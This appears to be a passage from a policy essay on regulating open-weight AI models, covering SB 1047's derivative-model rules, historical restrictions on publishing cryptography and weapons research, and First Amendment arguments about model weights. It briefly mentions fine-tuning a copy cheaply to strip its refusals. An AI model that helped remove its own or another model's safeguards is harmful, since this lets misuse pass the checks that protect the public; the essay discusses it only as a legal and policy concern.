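The original developer also had to consider what others might do with the model. Under the final text, someone who fine-tuned it heavily enough became the developer of a new covered model and took on the duties. *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply by the bill's supporters to House Democrats, puts the limit at $10 million of training costs. That was only half of the test, because the fine-tuning also had to use at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 20.8 million hours to do this, and at 4 dollars an hour the cost would be

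20.8 million × $4 ≈ $83 million.

At that price, a company could spend $50 million modifying a model and the original developer would still be responsible for it. The $10 million condition would matter only if computing became much cheaper.

The committee doubted that developers could guarantee a model's safety against so much further training. It cited leaked figures, possibly unreliable, that put the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI said that fine-tuning began to change its models' behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at 200,000 tokens. The original training therefore used

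(1.3 × 10¹³) ÷ (2 × 10⁵) = 65 million

times as much text. Small changes in behaviour are not the same as dangerous abilities, but the limit was clearly far too high to separate harmless modifications from dangerous ones. The European threshold of one third of the original compute has the same weakness.

The final text also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this leaves out a copy fine-tuned for $100 to remove its refusals. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative as any copy or modified version, so the omission was probably unintended. A court would probably not have let developers ignore cheap fine-tuning anyway, because a separate provision required them to test for the risks of modification.

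### Objections and replies

The start-up investor Y Combinator claimed that the "kill switch" and the safety tests could amount to a de facto ban on open-source AI. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, replied that the shutdown duty was never meant to cover models outside the developer's control, and that recent amendments had made this clear. He was right about the amended bill, but the critics had good reason to read the February text differently. In August, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li still argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone might delete, although by then the bill no longer required developers to be able to delete other people's copies.

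The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill would burden start-ups. According to its *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. This was a misreading, because the duties fell on "developers", a term the June amendments had already limited to people who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one on a very large scale. The firm also counted three existing models above the limit of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but it used their total training compute, while the limit applied only to further training of a model that was already covered.

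The objection to legal liability was stronger. The Chamber of Commerce thought responsibility should rest with the user who meant to do harm. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* describes the fear that Meta would stop publishing its models to reduce its exposure, leaving small companies with nothing to build on. Wiener answered that people could already sue a developer whose model contributed to harm. Andreessen Horowitz replied that contracts between developers and users usually limit such claims. But a hospital that suffers an attack usually has no contract with the developer of the attacker's model, so the firm's reply covers only some cases.

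The August amendments reduced this exposure. Developers had to take "reasonable care" rather than give "reasonable assurance" of safety, and they faced the main civil penalties only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat. The maximum penalty was 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. Calvin explains that a developer would not be liable if an attacker could have built a dangerous model just as easily without its help.

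The final text also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, not counting other covered models. This was a sensible answer to the problem of many small steps, because a developer couldn't excuse a dangerous release just by showing that the last large model provided the same information. The developer could still argue that the attacker would have used the earlier model and caused the same harm, which would have left courts with a difficult judgement about marginal risk.

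### When a duty amounts to a ban

A safety duty amounts to a ban on open weights when no one who publishes them can satisfy it, however careful or rich. A duty to get an audit is not a ban, even if the audit is expensive, because a developer can pay for it and still publish. New technology can also change whether a duty is a ban. A duty to be able to stop every copy would no longer be one if someone invented tamper-resistant weights that could be shut down remotely.

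By this test, the final bill did not ban open weights in general. A developer could write the protocol, test the model, hire an auditor and keep the ability to stop its own copies. Tracing harmful actions to the model is difficult when strangers run copies of it, but the bill required this only "to the extent reasonably possible". A volunteer group might have struggled to keep paying for the annual audits, which had no stated end, but such a group was unlikely to train a $100 million model.

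The rule on release was more restrictive. A developer could not make a covered model available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. If a model was dangerous only without its safeguards, its developer might offer it as a monitored service but probably couldn't publish the weights. The bill would therefore have banned the open release of some models because of what they could do. Critics were right that it favoured closed models, although any test that can block a release has the same effect.

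The objection about uncertainty also remained. The bill set no numerical limit for "unreasonable risk", and a publisher would have had to predict what strangers would do with its model for years after release, with no way to correct a wrong guess.

### The governor's reasons

The Assembly approved the final bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to Bustamante. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) does not mention open weights or the shutdown duty. He objected that the bill regulated models by their cost and size, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that it applied strict standards to a large model's basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

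Newsom accepted that California should not wait for a catastrophe and might need to act alone, but he wanted rules based on better evidence. In a response published by California Senate District 11, Wiener said the governor had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

The criticism of the compute threshold looks stronger in hindsight, because Kimi K3 was below it and still worried officials in Washington enough that they discussed restrictions. The bill let a state agency revise the compute figure from 2027, but not the requirement that training cost more than $100 million, so models would gradually have fallen outside its scope as computing got cheaper. Newsom's concern about where a model is used is less helpful for open weights. Someone who publishes weights can't know whether a user will run them in a power station or a classroom, so a rule based on the setting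 can bind the user but gives the publisher little guidance about whether to release them.

### Later state laws

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but relies mainly on disclosure. Developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deploying it, so these duties cover open weights. The law doesn't require a shutdown capability or forbid release, and a company that publishes weights can comply with all of it.

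New York's RAISE Act came closer to restricting publication. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Amendments in 2026 replaced that prohibition with disclosure duties similar to California's.

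## Earlier attempts to keep mathematics and science unpublished

Disclosure laws like California's SB 53 leave developers free to publish their models. Opponents of stricter rules often object that an AI model is only mathematics, which no government should outlaw. Governments have tried before to keep mathematical and scientific work unpublished, notably in cryptography, nuclear weapons and influenza research. They had the most trouble suppressing ideas that other people could work out independently, but nobody can work out a model's weights that way.

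### What Andreessen and Horowitz say an official told them

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded the investment firm that campaigned against SB 1047. In July 2024 they endorsed Donald Trump on a podcast, partly because of a conversation they said they had with the Biden White House about AI. According to Fortune (2024), Andreessen said officials had threatened to "classify any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction", as the government had done with physics in the nuclear era, and claimed he was quoting them word for word.

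Horowitz gave a slightly different version in The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026). He recalled arguing that "at the core, AI is math", so restricting models would mean either outlawing parts of mathematics or limiting how much of it people can do. An official he doesn't name replied that the government could do that and had done it with nuclear physics in the 1940s.

The two versions agree in substance, but they come from business partners who were arguing against regulation. No government participant appears to have publicly confirmed or denied the remark. In March 2026 David Sacks responded "True" to a video of Andreessen's complaints, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), but nothing shows that he was at the meeting. Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* reports that the journalist Bari Weiss also raised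 Andreessen's account with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman said he had never heard officials propose that only a few companies could build AI, according to TechCrunch. His answer contradicts a different part of Andreessen's story and doesn't settle whether anyone talked about classifying mathematics.

The Biden administration's published decisions conflicted with the remark. Two weeks after the podcast, a Commerce Department report advised against immediate restrictions on open weights, and the January 2025 export rule exempted published weights. An official may well have made the remark, but no plan to act on it has become public.

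The comparison with physics is also inexact, because American law kept weapon designs and the production of bomb material secret while universities continued to teach and publish nuclear physics. Horowitz wonders whether secrecy explains what he sees as slow progress in fundamental physics since the 1940s, though he admits he doesn't know what stayed classified. His stronger point is that Soviet spies obtained the bomb's design anyway.

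Secrecy has sometimes worked. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of possible AI rules, describes how physicists began withholding their results early in the Second World War, before the government required it. One unpublished measurement showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong, turned to heavy water instead and never obtained enough of it. The secret was a single new result known to a few people, all of whom wanted to protect it.

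### Cryptography from 1977 to 1981

In cryptography, officials were worried about mathematics itself. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised a way for strangers to exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. In a toy version, the recipient picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, together with the number 3. To send the message 4, anyone can calculate

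4³ = 64 = 33 + 31

and send the remainder, 31. The recipient has kept a private number, 7, and calculates

31⁷ = 27,512,614,111 = 33 × 833,715,579 + 4,

where the remainder is the original message. An eavesdropper who splits 33 into its two primes can work out the private number. That is easy here, but nobody knows how to do it in a reasonable time with ordinary computers when the primes are hundreds of digits long.

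The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had reason to dislike the publication of cryptography research. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) lists the government's fears. Foreign governments might adopt codes that the NSA couldn't break, or notice weaknesses in their old ones. They might also learn something that helped them break American codes, some of which ran on equipment designed to last for decades.

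In 1977, while the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) was preparing a symposium with several papers on the new cryptographic methods, Joseph Meyer wrote to warn that the institute and the speakers might face prosecution under arms export law. Meyer worked for the NSA but gave only his home address. The work at issue included research by Martin Hellman and others at Stanford University, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The IEEE held the symposium anyway, and faculty advisers presented some of their students' papers to secure legal backing from the universities. The government took no action. The NSA's director later denied that the agency had tried to suppress research, and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

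In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device that George Davida, a professor there, had invented. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him under a 1951 law to keep the invention secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order gave no reasons, end date or route of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they had planned to sell. After public protests, officials lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' order in October.

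Research grants gave the government a less visible way to control publication. In 1980 the NSA reviewed proposals that Adleman and Rivest had sent to the National Science Foundation, and warned that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security. The foundation funded Adleman on condition that he report any result that might need classification and delay publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. MIT objected to the same wording for Rivest and negotiated different terms. Such conditions would have less effect on frontier AI, because companies pay for most of that research.

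The American Council on Education, an association of universities, then set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to find a compromise. The group considered compulsory review by the NSA and rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearance and couldn't judge how much secrecy the agency needed. It recommended instead that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA at the same time as to a journal. The agency could suggest changes or delays, and an author who disagreed could ask for a nonbinding review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.

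Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He thought it too hard to separate basic research from knowledge that applies directly to a working system, and he feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review. By 1982 authors had submitted about 46 papers. The NSA saw a security problem in two of them and reached an agreement with the author in both cases. It still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might get through.

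This arrangement suited a small field. Wallerstein counts a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew each other, and fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA also used cryptography, so its staff could judge the papers they read. A single machine-learning conference now accepts thousands of papers, and no government agency knows the subject as well as the leading companies do.

The cryptographers' work also protected the public. Wallerstein had already noted that strong encryption could defend American businesses against sabotage of their data, so too much secrecy might weaken national security. Methods like the one above later became the basis of secure payments on the internet. Supporters of open weights similarly argue that publication helps defenders, but a capable model can also be used to attack, while encryption mainly protects its users.

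### When a court may stop a publication

None of the cryptography disputes of those years led to a court ruling on whether the government may forbid publication. The main tests come from two cases about newspapers.

In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that let judges close a newspaper they found malicious or scandalous. It held that the First Amendment's press clause exists chiefly to prevent restraints before publication. Courts could punish unlawful publication afterwards, but could block it beforehand only in a few exceptional cases, such as to keep the sailing dates of troop ships secret in wartime.

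In 1971 the US government asked the courts to stop *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions in Vietnam. The Supreme Court refused by six votes to three. It said that there is a heavy presumption against the constitutionality of any prior restraint, and that the government hadn't overcome it. Justice Potter Stewart would allow a restraint only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Lawyers often treat his phrase as the test, although only one other justice joined his opinion.

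Stewart's wording asks for certainty and speed as well as serious harm. Information that gives a terrorist group a 1 per cent chance of killing ten million people has an expected toll of

0.01 × 10,000,000 = 100,000 deaths,

but it doesn't "surely" cause any. Read strictly, the test would let a newspaper print it. A judge who finds that intolerable has to relax one of the conditions, which is arguably what happened in 1979.

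### The article on the hydrogen bomb

Federal law treats nuclear weapons more strictly than cryptography. The Atomic Energy Act defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy, except data that officials have declassified. The definition applies no matter who produced the data. A physicist who worked out a bomb design alone would hold a government secret from the moment of writing it down, so lawyers call such information "born secret".

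In February 1979 the freelance writer Howard Morland finished an article for the political magazine *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. He wanted to show that official secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security. The magazine asked the Energy Department to check the manuscript's technical details. The department replied that much of the text was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and on 8 March the government sued.

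In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin found that an article on the hydrogen bomb could help a medium-sized country avoid some dead ends in developing the weapon, though it did not provide full instructions for building one. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", he wrote, because the work takes a large industry and skilled scientists. By his count, only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on nuclear weapons, swore that the article contained design concepts missing from the public literature.

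Warren distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers on three grounds: those papers were historical, the government had shown little harm from their publication beyond embarrassment, and no statute like the Atomic Energy Act had applied. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would damage press freedom, which later courts could restore, but wrongly allowing publication might help to bring about a nuclear war. On 26 March he barred the magazine from publishing the technical passages and said that, to his knowledge, no American court had restrained a publication in this way before.

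Warren formally found that publication "will result in direct, immediate and irreparable damage", which is close to Stewart's standard, but in his explanation he wrote only that the article "could" reduce the time some countries needed to build the bomb. He also relied on a "disparity of risk", in effect letting the size of the danger make up for its uncertainty. That reasoning is understandable for hydrogen bombs, but it would justify a great deal of censorship if courts applied it to every danger someone calls catastrophic.

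The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction because newer articles and other material had made the key concepts public (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, second ruling, 1979). He refused. In September a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter that explained much of the same material. The government dropped its suit, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article that autumn. No higher court ruled on the injunction or the born-secret rule.

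The case collapsed because the judge's order restrained only one magazine, and other people could reach the same conclusions. The government also made matters worse for itself by suing, because it showed every reader that Morland had got something important right. An order against the developer of an unpublished AI model would work better, at least until the model leaks or a rival releases its own, because nobody else has the file.

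### The influenza papers of 2011 to 2013

The Federation of American Scientists, which urged Warren to let the two sides negotiate, warned that biology might one day produce knowledge too destructive to publish. In 2011 two laboratories reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass between ferrets through the air. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin sent its paper to *Nature*.

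In December 2011 an American advisory board on biosecurity recommended that both journals publish the conclusions but leave out the methods that would let others repeat the work. The recommendation wasn't binding, and it required a way to give the missing details to laboratories that needed them, for example to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. Officials didn't find a workable one. One obstacle was that under export law, as described earlier, a restricted copy can need a licence when a public one doesn't.

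The board changed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised manuscripts and new evidence. It backed publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by twelve votes to six. Its members now thought the papers were less immediately useful to an attacker, and more useful to people monitoring outbreaks, than they had first believed. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. None of the ferrets that caught Fouchier's altered virus through the air had died from it, which early press coverage had left unclear.

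The Dutch government had more power than the American board, because European export rules cover technology for certain dangerous viruses. It told Fouchier that sending his paper to a foreign journal required an export licence. He applied under protest in April 2012 and received the licence within days. His hospital went to court to establish that he had never needed it.

In September 2013 a Dutch district court sided with the government. European rules exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain, but the judges held that the work had a practical aim, to make the virus spread through the air, and that the paper went beyond what was already public. In 2015 an appeal court set the judgment aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the law had required a licence. The courts have therefore still not settled whether a European government can require scientists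 to get a licence before they submit a paper.

Neither the American advice nor the Dutch licensing requirement prevented full publication, but they set different precedents. The American board could only make recommendations, so it had to persuade the journals and could change its position without a court case. The Dutch government showed that a licensing rule written for goods could be applied to a manuscript, although officials approved this one almost immediately. The months of delay gave scientists and governments time to argue about safety, and flu researchers voluntarily paused similar experiments for a year.

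### Classifying AI research

Some people who fear superintelligence want AI research to become secret too. Mark and Scher examined how American courts would treat a law that let officials classify such research. Scher has more sympathy for such laws than most, since he co-wrote the draft treaty to halt frontier AI, which would ban some research outright. But he and Mark conclude that enforcing one would be a "classic prior restraint", which courts presume to be unconstitutional.

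Classifying a document does not by itself restrain anyone outside the government. The Pentagon Papers were already classified when the newspapers got them, and the restraint began only when the government went to court to stop publication. Officials who classified a new training method would also have to go to court to stop a researcher from publishing it, and persuade a judge that this particular paper would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Prosecuting the researcher afterwards is also awkward, because a public trial can reveal more of the secret.

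Mark and Scher expect courts to protect academic research and probably commercial research, perhaps less strongly. They doubt that speculative dangers, even existential ones, would be enough to justify restricting it. In 1979 the government could point to nuclear explosions, but no AI system had caused anything comparable when they wrote in September 2025. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is more concrete evidence of danger, but the damage was repairable. A research paper is also several steps away from any harm, because somebody would have to read it, obtain thousands of chips, train a model and then misuse or lose control of it.

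An AI version of the born-secret rule would be especially hard to defend. Suppose Congress restricted all data on methods that make large models cheaper to train. A doctoral student who found such a method on a university server would have to stop talking about it before knowing whether it mattered, and might commit an offence by asking a supervisor about it. A narrower law could let officials classify specific results after a review, with a deadline and an appeal. Mark and Scher think agencies would need new legislation for such powers.

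They are more optimistic about a licence to release a model, which they treat as an administrative prior restraint. Courts have allowed licensing of protected expression, such as films, when the law sets clear standards, requires a prompt decision, allows review by a court and places the burden of justifying a refusal on the government. The secret benchmark in the American voluntary testing programme would be hard to reconcile with the requirement for clear standards if the government ever used it to refuse releases. These requirements apply only if publishing weights is protected expression, which courts have yet to decide.

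### An algorithm, a paper and a file of weights

When people object that rules on AI would outlaw mathematics, they may have in mind a theorem or algorithm, a paper that describes it, or a file of trained weights. The objection is strongest for the first. The basic step in training a model is

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error,

where the slope shows how the error changes when the weight increases. Anyone who knows calculus can derive this rule, and many people did so independently. To suppress it, a government would have to control what people teach and work out on paper. Andreessen's fear that linear algebra could become a state secret describes something both oppressive and impossible, since every engineering student learns it.

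New algorithms are slightly easier to keep secret than old ones, as company trade secrets show. But a company binds employees who agreed to its terms, while a law against discovering or discussing a better training method binds everyone, including people who discover it independently. The treaty draft's research ban is open to this objection regardless of its purpose.

A paper is expression in the ordinary sense, because one person writes it to explain something to others. The objection to restricting publication therefore remains strong, but the hydrogen bomb and influenza cases show that judges and governments don't treat it as absolute. They have been most willing to restrict technical details that help someone make a weapon, and least able to justify restrictions when the same facts were already scattered through public sources. A paper on removing a model's refusals is a hard case. It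 describes a general method that safety researchers need to understand, and the method is dangerous mainly because capable weights are already available.

The objection is weak when applied to the weights themselves. A file of weights consists of numbers, as do a digital photograph, a payroll database and a computer virus, and laws already limit what people may do with each of those. In the encryption example, the method is mathematics that anyone may study, while the private number 7 is a particular key. A law against publishing a bank's key would still let anyone do arithmetic with 7. The comparison is limited because the bank wants to keep its key secret, while an open-weight developer wants to publish its weights. The developer may still have a free-expression claim, but not on the grounds that the file is mathematics.

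No one can rediscover a particular set of weights the way they might rediscover a theorem. Two runs of the same training program on the same data produce different weights if they start from different random numbers. A mathematician who has never seen Kimi K3's weights can't derive them, though a company with enough chips could train a model that does similar things. A ban on releasing weights would still let that company use every published equation.

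Horowitz's point about limiting how much mathematics people can do applies better to compute thresholds. But 10²⁶ operations is an industrial quantity. If eight billion people each did one calculation a second, they would need

10²⁶ ÷ (8 × 10⁹) = 1.25 × 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 400 million years. A limit at that level restricts what a company may do with a building full of chips and leaves everyone's own calculations alone.

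A carelessly drafted rule on weights could still cover research. Scientists who study how models work sometimes publish small sets of a model's internal numbers or a table of its answers. If a release ban borrowed the Senate defence bill's broad definition of a derivative, which includes models derived from another model's training outputs, researchers might reasonably wonder whether their published data counted. Davida raised a similar problem in 1981, when he doubted that officials could separate basic research from a working system. The line is easier to draw for weights, because a law can forbid publishing a file that runs as a covered model and expressly exempt papers, algorithms and measurements.

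## Encryption code, model weights and freedom of expression

A developer may defend publishing model weights as speech even if they can't defend the weights as mathematics. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws that abridge freedom of speech, and American courts have applied it to computer programs since the 1990s. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether the amendment covers model weights. Vagle (2026) called the question unclear on 28 October in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*. The nearest precedents are two cases about export licences for encryption software and one about a program that unlocks DVDs.

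### Bernstein's encryption program

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a paper, in two short computer programs and later in English instructions for writing such programs. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to "export" any of these versions. Under later rules, exporting encryption software included posting it on a website that people abroad could reach.

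Bernstein sued and won in the district court. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld his victory by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. The majority began by distinguishing source code from object code. Programmers write and read source code, which looks like a mixture of English and algebra. A compiler program turns it into object code, the ones and zeros that a machine carries out. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations.

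The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer without telling the user anything. The majority replied that a computer can't use source code until someone compiles it, and that a text doesn't lose its protection just because it also has a practical function. This reply fit Snuffle well, since the code filled less than four printed pages and couldn't encrypt anything as written because it lacked a component it needed.

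Because the code was expression, the judges treated the export rules as a licensing system for scientific publication and found them unconstitutional. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the President, who had no deadline, and no court could review a refusal.

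The ruling protected only some code, although people often summarise it as "code is speech". The majority said that much software is surely not expressive. In a footnote, they declined to decide whether object code has any protection, because Snuffle didn't involve it and nobody had submitted evidence about how cryptographers use it to communicate. Mark and Scher, who compare model weights to object code, mistakenly report this as a finding that object code is not protected. The dissenting judge, T.G. Nelson, thought encryption source code was more like a tool than speech, because most people who obtain it want to keep their messages secret, not discuss the method.

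The opinion isn't binding either. On 30 September 1999, the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, and in 2003 a district judge dismissed what remained of the case because officials weren't threatening to enforce the rules against Bernstein.

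### Junger's website and Corley's DVD program

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. He wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but would need a licence to export an electronic version. He never applied for a licence and challenged the rules in court.

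In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The court compared code with a musical score, which musicians can read but most people can't. It added that courts should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. National security might justify the export rules for encryption code, but the evidence didn't settle whether it did. Because the government had relaxed those rules, the court sent the case back for the lower court to consider the new version, and it never decided how much protection source code has.

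In 1999 Eric Corley posted DeCSS, a program that removes the encryption on DVDs, on the website of his magazine for hackers. Film studios sued him under a 1998 copyright law that forbids distributing such tools. A district judge ordered him not to post the program or knowingly link to sites that offered it, and the Second Circuit upheld the order in 2001 in *Universal v. Corley*.

The judges agreed that a program can be speech, even as object code, which experienced programmers can often read. But unlike a recipe, which does nothing until a cook understands and follows it, a program can work anywhere in the world after a single click. They compared DeCSS with a skeleton key with a slogan on it. A law against such keys targets their ability to open locks, so the government may restrict them even though doing so also restricts the slogan.

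The judges therefore applied intermediate scrutiny. Under this standard, the government needs a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and its rule must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. If the judges had found that the law targeted the ideas in the program, they would have applied strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means of serving it.

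The judges upheld the order even though DeCSS was already widely available online. Their ruling helps a government's case for restricting a model when similar ones are public. But the order followed a trial about one program that clearly fell under an existing ban, whereas a licensing rule for weights would apply to every covered developer before anyone had shown that a particular file was dangerous.

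Most of the practical freedom to publish encryption came from officials rather than judges. Under the rules of January 2000, a programmer could post encryption source code without a licence by sending the government a copy or the web address. Since 2021, only code that uses non-standard cryptography has required this notice. American companies had wanted to compete with foreign sellers of strong encryption, and the government found it increasingly hard to justify stopping them. Supporters of open weights can make the same commercial argument, but the change of policy left them without a Supreme Court ruling on code.

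In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend export rules on files for 3D-printed guns while a later lawsuit over them continued. It relied on the public interest in national security and did not decide whether the files were speech.

### Training code, weights and outputs

A court could treat some parts of an AI system differently from others. Engineers write, read and teach training code, so it closely resembles the code in the encryption cases. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect it, as they do with research.

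Salib (2024) argues that outputs, the text, images and code that a finished model produces for a user, aren't protected speech. He says developers don't speak through a model, just as parents don't speak through their children, and that someone who asks a question isn't the author of the answer. Mark and Scher disagree in part. They think that when people use a model to create text, courts will protect it as an amplified form of the user's own speech, even if the user doesn't fully control the wording.

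Whether a model's outputs are protected speech doesn't settle whether its weights are. Someone may have a right to use a language model to write a pamphlet without having a right to download the model, just as a writer can hire a commercial printer without owning a press. But a ban on printing presses would threaten freedom of the press even though a press is a machine. For the same reason, a restriction on weights may need some justification whether or not the weights are speech.

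### Why weights may not be speech

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, points out that people rarely use weights to tell each other anything. They load them into a computer to make it do something. Even a skilled engineer who looks at the numbers can't tell what they mean without running the model or analysing it with other software. Bernstein's program took four pages, but printing a trillion weights at 500 to a page would take

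10¹² ÷ 500 = 2 × 10⁹ pages,

and none of those two billion pages would tell a reader anything.

Researchers can learn a great deal by studying model weights, but Rozenshtein argues that this doesn't make the weights speech. He borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr. Taking apart a new padlock may be the best way to learn how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. If an object became speech whenever people could learn about it by examining it, the First Amendment would apply to almost everything.

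*Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also describes distributing weights as conduct rather than speech. Mark and Scher compare an AI model to a skyscraper. They say a skyscraper's plans communicate ideas between architects and engineers, but the First Amendment does not protect its lift shafts and foundations. They acknowledge that the comparison is weaker for a language model, because its function is to produce expression.

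The argument that weights are unreadable may also depend on the evidence in each case. The judges in Bernstein relied on cryptographers' statements, which the government didn't rebut, about how they used source code. A developer could submit similar statements from researchers who publish small models to show where a model stores a fact or how it does arithmetic. A court might well accept that those weights are part of a scientific argument. A company that posts a trillion-parameter model to attract customers would have more difficulty persuading a court that it is making a scientific argument.

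Rozenshtein accepts that a restriction on weights could be unconstitutional if it kept people from using a model at all. He thinks this will rarely matter, since most users rely on closed models or cloud services. That reasoning fits ordinary chatbot users better than it fits a hospital that can't send its records to a supplier or an investigator whose requests a hosted model refuses. He also accepts that someone might publish weights as a protest against regulation. A court would then apply a standard like the one in Corley's case, and the government could still win if it had an important reason unrelated to the protest.

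### Why weights may be speech

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, thinks the weights of a language model deserve more protection than algorithms, which reverses the usual ranking of code and weights. He reasons that algorithms are instructions for doing something, whereas weights are data representing a large body of human speech. People also choose which texts go into the training data and how much influence each source has. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court described presenting a "curated compilation of speech originally created by others" as expressive activity.

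On this view, it doesn't matter that nobody can read the weights directly, because nobody can read the marks on a compact disc either, and the First Amendment covers instrumental music that has no literal meaning. Paradis adds that a model can have a point of view. A model trained only on transcripts from Fox News would behave differently from one trained on MSNBC, and Chinese officials review models because they care which ideas the models express.

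Paradis admits that weights are much further from the original texts than a compressed recording is from a song. A disc player plays the same song each time, whereas a language model can produce endless passages that its developer never read and may disagree with. In *NetChoice*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted whether a company is expressing itself when it leaves choices to an AI tool. Paradis has the better argument against a law that bans models for their political views, but he is less persuasive when a law applies to a model because it can break into a hospital's network, whatever opinions its training data contained.

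Other precedents support treating data as speech. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that limited the sale of records showing which drugs doctors prescribed, and said that creating and sharing information is speech. Rozenshtein responds to the comparison between weights and scientific data by arguing that people mainly use weights to run a model, not to describe the world. He also discusses a submission in which the Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and others warned the US government that export controls on weights could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue".

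The First Amendment also protects people who receive speech. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to return a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the American recipients, since the foreign authors had no First Amendment rights to assert. Under a ban on Chinese weights, a Chinese company would likewise have little standing to object, but an American researcher could claim a right to receive its model. The researcher would still have to show that a file of weights is enough like a pamphlet to get the same protection.

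National security can outweigh a free-speech claim. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the app. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and relied on the danger that China could collect data about 170 million American users. A company that runs Kimi K3 on its own servers doesn't send data to Beijing, so the government would need another justification for restricting the model, such as hidden faults in it.

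Congress has also limited the 1977 emergency-powers law that officials might use for sanctions. The President can't use it to block trade in "informational materials", which include books, films and recordings in any format. In 2020 two federal judges relied on this exemption to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. American users of Chinese models could try the same argument, although a court may find weights less obviously informational than videos.

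### Safety laws as an indirect burden

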